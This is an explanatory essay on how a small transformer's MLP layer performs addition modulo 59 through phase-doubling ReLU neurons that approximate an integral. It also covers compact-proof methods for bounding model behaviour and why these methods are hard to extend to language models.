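The most completely explained MLP layer belongs to a small transformer that adds two numbers modulo 59. In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) showed that the layer's ReLU neurons together approximate an integral. This let them bound the difference between the layer's output and the integral for any input, without running the model on the inputs. The method relies on the task having only 3,481 possible inputs and on the neurons being unusually regular, and it still leaves out some small terms.

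### Adding numbers on a circle

Addition modulo 59 works like a clock with 59 hours, so 40 + 30 gives 11. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) found that a one-layer transformer trained on addition modulo 113 places the numbers around circles. Its embedding matrix turns each number $a$ into $\cos(ka)$ and $\sin(ka)$ for five frequencies $k$, each a whole number times $2\pi/113$. The output weights read $\cos(k(a+b))$ and $\sin(k(a+b))$ from the MLP activations. The logit of each answer $c$ is roughly a sum of terms $\cos(k(a+b-c))$, which all reach their maximum when $c$ is the right answer.

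Nanda and colleagues also fitted quadratic polynomials in the sines and cosines to 433 of the 512 neurons. Replacing those neurons with the polynomials raised the loss by only 3%. But they got the polynomials by running the model on all 12,769 pairs of numbers, so the polynomials describe what the neurons output, not how ReLU and the weights produce it.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, studied a simpler model that adds modulo 59 and always gives both numbers the same attention weight. The MLP layer therefore receives the midpoint of two points on a circle:

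$$\tfrac12\big[(\cos ka, \sin ka) + (\cos kb, \sin kb)\big] = \cos\!\big(\tfrac{k(a-b)}{2}\big)\,(\cos s, \sin s), \qquad s = \tfrac{k(a+b)}{2}.$$

The angle $s$ is half the angle the model needs, so the MLP layer has to double it. Zhong and colleagues confirmed that it does, but again by trying all the inputs.

### One frequency and one phase per neuron

Yip and colleagues trained a model of the same design with 512 neurons, and it reached perfect accuracy. It uses the four frequencies 12, 18, 21 and 22 times $2\pi/59$. For most neurons, one frequency accounts for more than 96% of the variance in the pre-activation, and one frequency accounts for more than 98% of the variance in the weights from the neuron to the logits. These two frequencies are almost always the same.

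Apart from its scale, such a neuron needs only one more number to describe it, an angle $\phi$ called its phase:

$$\text{pre-activation} \propto \cos\!\big(\tfrac{k(a-b)}{2}\big)\cos(s+\phi), \qquad \text{weight to answer } c \propto \cos(kc+2\phi).$$

The phase in the output weights is twice the phase in the input weights. This doubling makes the layer work.

The factor $\cos(k(a-b)/2)$ is the same for every neuron with frequency $k$. If it is positive, it passes through ReLU unchanged and multiplies the whole sum. If it is negative, its size still passes through, and the minus sign shifts every phase by $\pi$. The output weights don't change, because they use twice the phase, and a shift of $2\pi$ has no effect. Leaving this factor aside, the neurons with frequency $k$ contribute

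$$\sum_i w_i\, \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\cos(s+\phi_i)\big)\cos(kc+2\phi_i),$$

where $w_i$ combines the scales of the neuron's input and output weights.

### From a sum of neurons to an integral

The phases are spread around the whole circle, so this sum resembles the area of a row of rectangles under a curve. Each neuron supplies one rectangle, with a width proportional to $w_i$ and a height equal to the rest of its term. With more and more neurons, the sum approaches

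$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\cos(s+\phi)\big)\cos(kc+2\phi)\,d\phi = \tfrac23\cos\big(k(a+b-c)\big).$$

To derive this, let $\theta = s+\phi$. Since $2s = k(a+b)$, the second cosine becomes $\cos(2\theta - k(a+b-c))$, which expands to

$$\cos 2\theta\,\cos\big(k(a+b-c)\big) + \sin 2\theta\,\sin\big(k(a+b-c)\big).$$

$\mathrm{ReLU}(\cos\theta)$ equals $\cos\theta$ between $-\pi/2$ and $\pi/2$ and is zero elsewhere. It is symmetric around zero, so the sine term integrates to zero. What remains is $\cos(k(a+b-c))$ times

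$$\int_{-\pi/2}^{\pi/2}\cos\theta\cos2\theta\,d\theta = \tfrac12\Big[\sin\theta+\tfrac13\sin3\theta\Big]_{-\pi/2}^{\pi/2} = \tfrac12\Big(\tfrac23+\tfrac23\Big) = \tfrac23.$$

Eight neurons are enough to see the doubling. Give them phases of 0°, 45°, 90° and so on up to 315°, and a width of $\pi/4$ each. For the answer $c = 0$, the output weights $\cos 2\phi$ are 1, 0, −1, 0, 1, 0, −1 and 0. The neurons at 0° and 180° add up to $\mathrm{ReLU}(\cos s) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-\cos s) = |\cos s|$, and those at 90° and 270° subtract $|\sin s|$. The total is

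$$\tfrac{\pi}{4}\big(|\cos s| - |\sin s|\big).$$

| $s$ | Eight neurons | $\tfrac23\cos 2s$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| 22.5° | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| 45° | 0 | 0 |
| 67.5° | −0.43 | −0.47 |
| 90° | −0.79 | −0.67 |
| 180° | 0.79 | 0.67 |

The sum completes a full cycle while $s$ goes only halfway around the circle, so its frequency is double that of the input. The largest error is 18% of the height of the true wave, and 16 evenly spaced neurons reduce it to 4%. (Zhong and colleagues had already noted that $|\cos s| - |\sin s|$ is close to $\cos 2s$, as one way a network could do the doubling.)

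Linear neurons with the same weights would contribute nothing, because the linear half of $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) = x/2 + |x|/2$ integrates to zero. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, tested this in two-layer networks that add modulo 23 and have the same doubled phases. They trained the networks with ReLU, then replaced it with other functions. Accuracy stayed at 100% with $|x|$ or $x^2$ but fell to about 4%, the level of guessing, with $x$ or $x^3$. These networks need a function with an even part, meaning a part that is the same for $x$ and $-x$, and a quadratic layer would work as well as ReLU.

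### Proof length as a measure of understanding

A formula that resembles a layer's behaviour could still be wrong on some inputs. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) proposed a stricter test: using the explanation to prove a minimum accuracy for the model. Running the model on every input proves its exact accuracy but requires no understanding. A good explanation should allow a much shorter proof, though the proof has to assume worst-case behaviour wherever the explanation doesn't cover what the model does.

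They tried this on 151 attention-only models that pick the largest of four numbers. Running all 16.8 million possible sequences took about $10^{14}$ operations and gave an average accuracy of 99.9%. A proof that split the model into its paths guaranteed at least 95% accuracy with about 34 million operations, and one that used more of the explanation guaranteed at least 70% with about 2 million.

Yip and colleagues applied this standard to the MLP layer. The layer has 131,072 weights, so running it on all 3,481 pairs takes about 456 million multiplications. They wanted to bound the error using an amount of computation that grows only in proportion to the number of weights, which rules out running the layer on each pair.

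The curve that the rectangles approximate is never steeper than 2, so at a distance $d$ from a neuron's phase, the rectangle's height is wrong by at most $2d$. Adding up these maximum errors over all the rectangles bounds the difference between the sum and the integral. The slope limit holds for every $a$, $b$ and $c$, so one pass over the neurons bounds the error for all inputs. The bound also includes an allowance for output phases that aren't exactly double the input phases.

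They applied the argument to the absolute-value half of ReLU and divided the errors by the average size of the integral. A layer that always output zero would score 1, so a bound below 1 shows that the explanation accounts for some of what the layer computes.

| Frequency | Actual error | Proved bound |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| 18 | 0.03 | 0.49 |
| 21 | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| 22 | 0.03 | 0.48 |

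The integral describes the layer well, but the proof guarantees a much looser fit, partly because the neurons' phases are unevenly spaced. For frequency 12, the gaps between neighbouring phases average 0.054 radians with a standard deviation of 0.049, which is nearly as irregular as random placement. By a rough calculation, equally weighted neurons at random phases would typically differ from the integral by about 30%, so the trained weights must compensate for most of the unevenness. Yip and colleagues could not find an efficient way to prove that the weights do this.

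The phases don't need to be evenly spaced if there are enough neurons. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that a ReLU network with random phases gives the right sum with a probability that approaches 1 as the number of neurons grows. In that construction, each neuron has a separate phase for each of the two numbers, and its output phase is the sum of those two phases.

The bounds also don't prove that the trained model adds correctly, because they omit several smaller terms, including the MLP's biases and the path around the MLP layer.

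### A second frequency in each neuron

The integral predicts logits proportional to $|\cos(k(a-b)/2)|\cos(k(a+b-c))$. This formula explained 86% of the variance in the model's logits, while $\cos(k(a+b-c))$ alone explained 98%. When Yip and colleagues looked only at the absolute-value half of ReLU, the full formula explained 99%.

They traced the difference to a weaker second frequency in each neuron, nearly always double the main one. Apart from its scale, it adds

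$$-\tfrac{\pi}{2}\cos\big(k(a-b)\big)\cos\big(k(a+b-c)\big)$$

to the logits. This helps where the main mechanism is weakest. If $a$ and $b$ lie on nearly opposite sides of the circle, their midpoint is close to the centre and gives almost no direction. But $\cos(k(a-b))$ is then close to −1, so the extra term favours the right answer.

The calculation applies ReLU to the second frequency alone, although the neuron applies it to the sum of both frequencies. This would usually be a mistake, but here the extra term comes entirely from the linear half of ReLU, which gives the same result whether the frequencies are added before or after it is applied.

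### The same pattern in other models

Yip and colleagues trained 150 more models from different random starts. In 100 of the 151 models, each neuron's input and output weights had the same main frequency. In another 27, the two frequencies differed in fewer than ten neurons. In 78 of the 100 models with no mismatches, the output phases closely followed twice the input phases at every main frequency.

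They computed bounds for 358 combinations of model and frequency across the 100 models. In 82% of these, the actual errors were all below 0.1, and the median bound was 47% of the error from always outputting zero. The explanation therefore fits most models trained this way, although these figures exclude the third of the models that failed the first check.

Training doesn't guarantee such regular neurons either. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (Memana, 2026) shows that a single neuron trained on this task does not always converge to a single frequency.

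### What a language model lacks

Several conditions made this explanation possible. Attention was constant, so the MLP's input was a fixed linear function of the two numbers. The model had only one layer, so the MLP received no input from earlier MLPs. The researchers also knew every possible input and the right answer to each.

In a language model, attention patterns depend on the text, and later MLP layers use the outputs of earlier ones. There are far too many possible inputs to list, and no formula gives the right next token.

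The regularity of the neurons may be the hardest condition to replace. Yip and colleagues could turn the sum into an integral because a single angle determines what each neuron does, and neurons with similar angles do similar things. Nobody has found an ordering like this for the thousands of neurons in a language model's MLP layer, many of which respond to unrelated things. Even for the small model, the analysis took a lot of mathematical work by hand, and Yip and colleagues say the approach needs automated tools to be practical.

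### Attempts to go further

Compact proofs have worked on one related family of networks. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) trained 100 networks with one layer of ReLU neurons to combine two rearrangements of five objects. There are 120 rearrangements, and therefore 14,400 pairs. For the proof, they build an idealized network that follows the explanation exactly. Because the task is symmetric, one run of this network gives the margin between the correct answer's logit and the next highest for every pair. If the real network's logits differ from the ideal ones by less than that margin, the real network must also be correct.

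The proof took about a third as long as running every pair and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks. For most of the others it guaranteed nothing, and many of these deviated from the explanation. A proof based on an older explanation of the same task guaranteed only 0% accuracy for every network. Interventions on the networks had not exposed the gaps in that explanation, and Wu and colleagues got similar results from the same interventions on a network that it could not fit. But a failed proof is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the worst-case assumptions may have been too pessimistic.

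*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) tries to generate such proofs automatically for small language models. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that reconstructs several layers from one shared set of features. The proof treats each neuron as if only its strongest feature were present and counts the others as error. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature supplies on average 30% of a neuron's total input from features, in absolute value. Training with a penalty raised this share to 80% but also increased reconstruction error by 20%.

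The resulting bounds apply to a single MLP layer and don't extend to the whole model, because each layer can magnify the errors it receives. If every layer could double them, an error in the first of 12 layers could grow 2,048-fold by the last. Gross and colleagues had met the same problem on a smaller scale, since a proof has to allow for the worst case unless it establishes how the errors combine.

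The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* sets a goal that doesn't require a proof, which is to estimate a network's outputs better than running it on random inputs would. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) achieves this for the average output of wide MLPs with random, untrained weights, using only those weights. Trained networks are harder, even tiny ones. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* collects networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters that perform simple algorithmic tasks. The center's researchers describe three of these networks, and they fully understand the smallest but not the largest.
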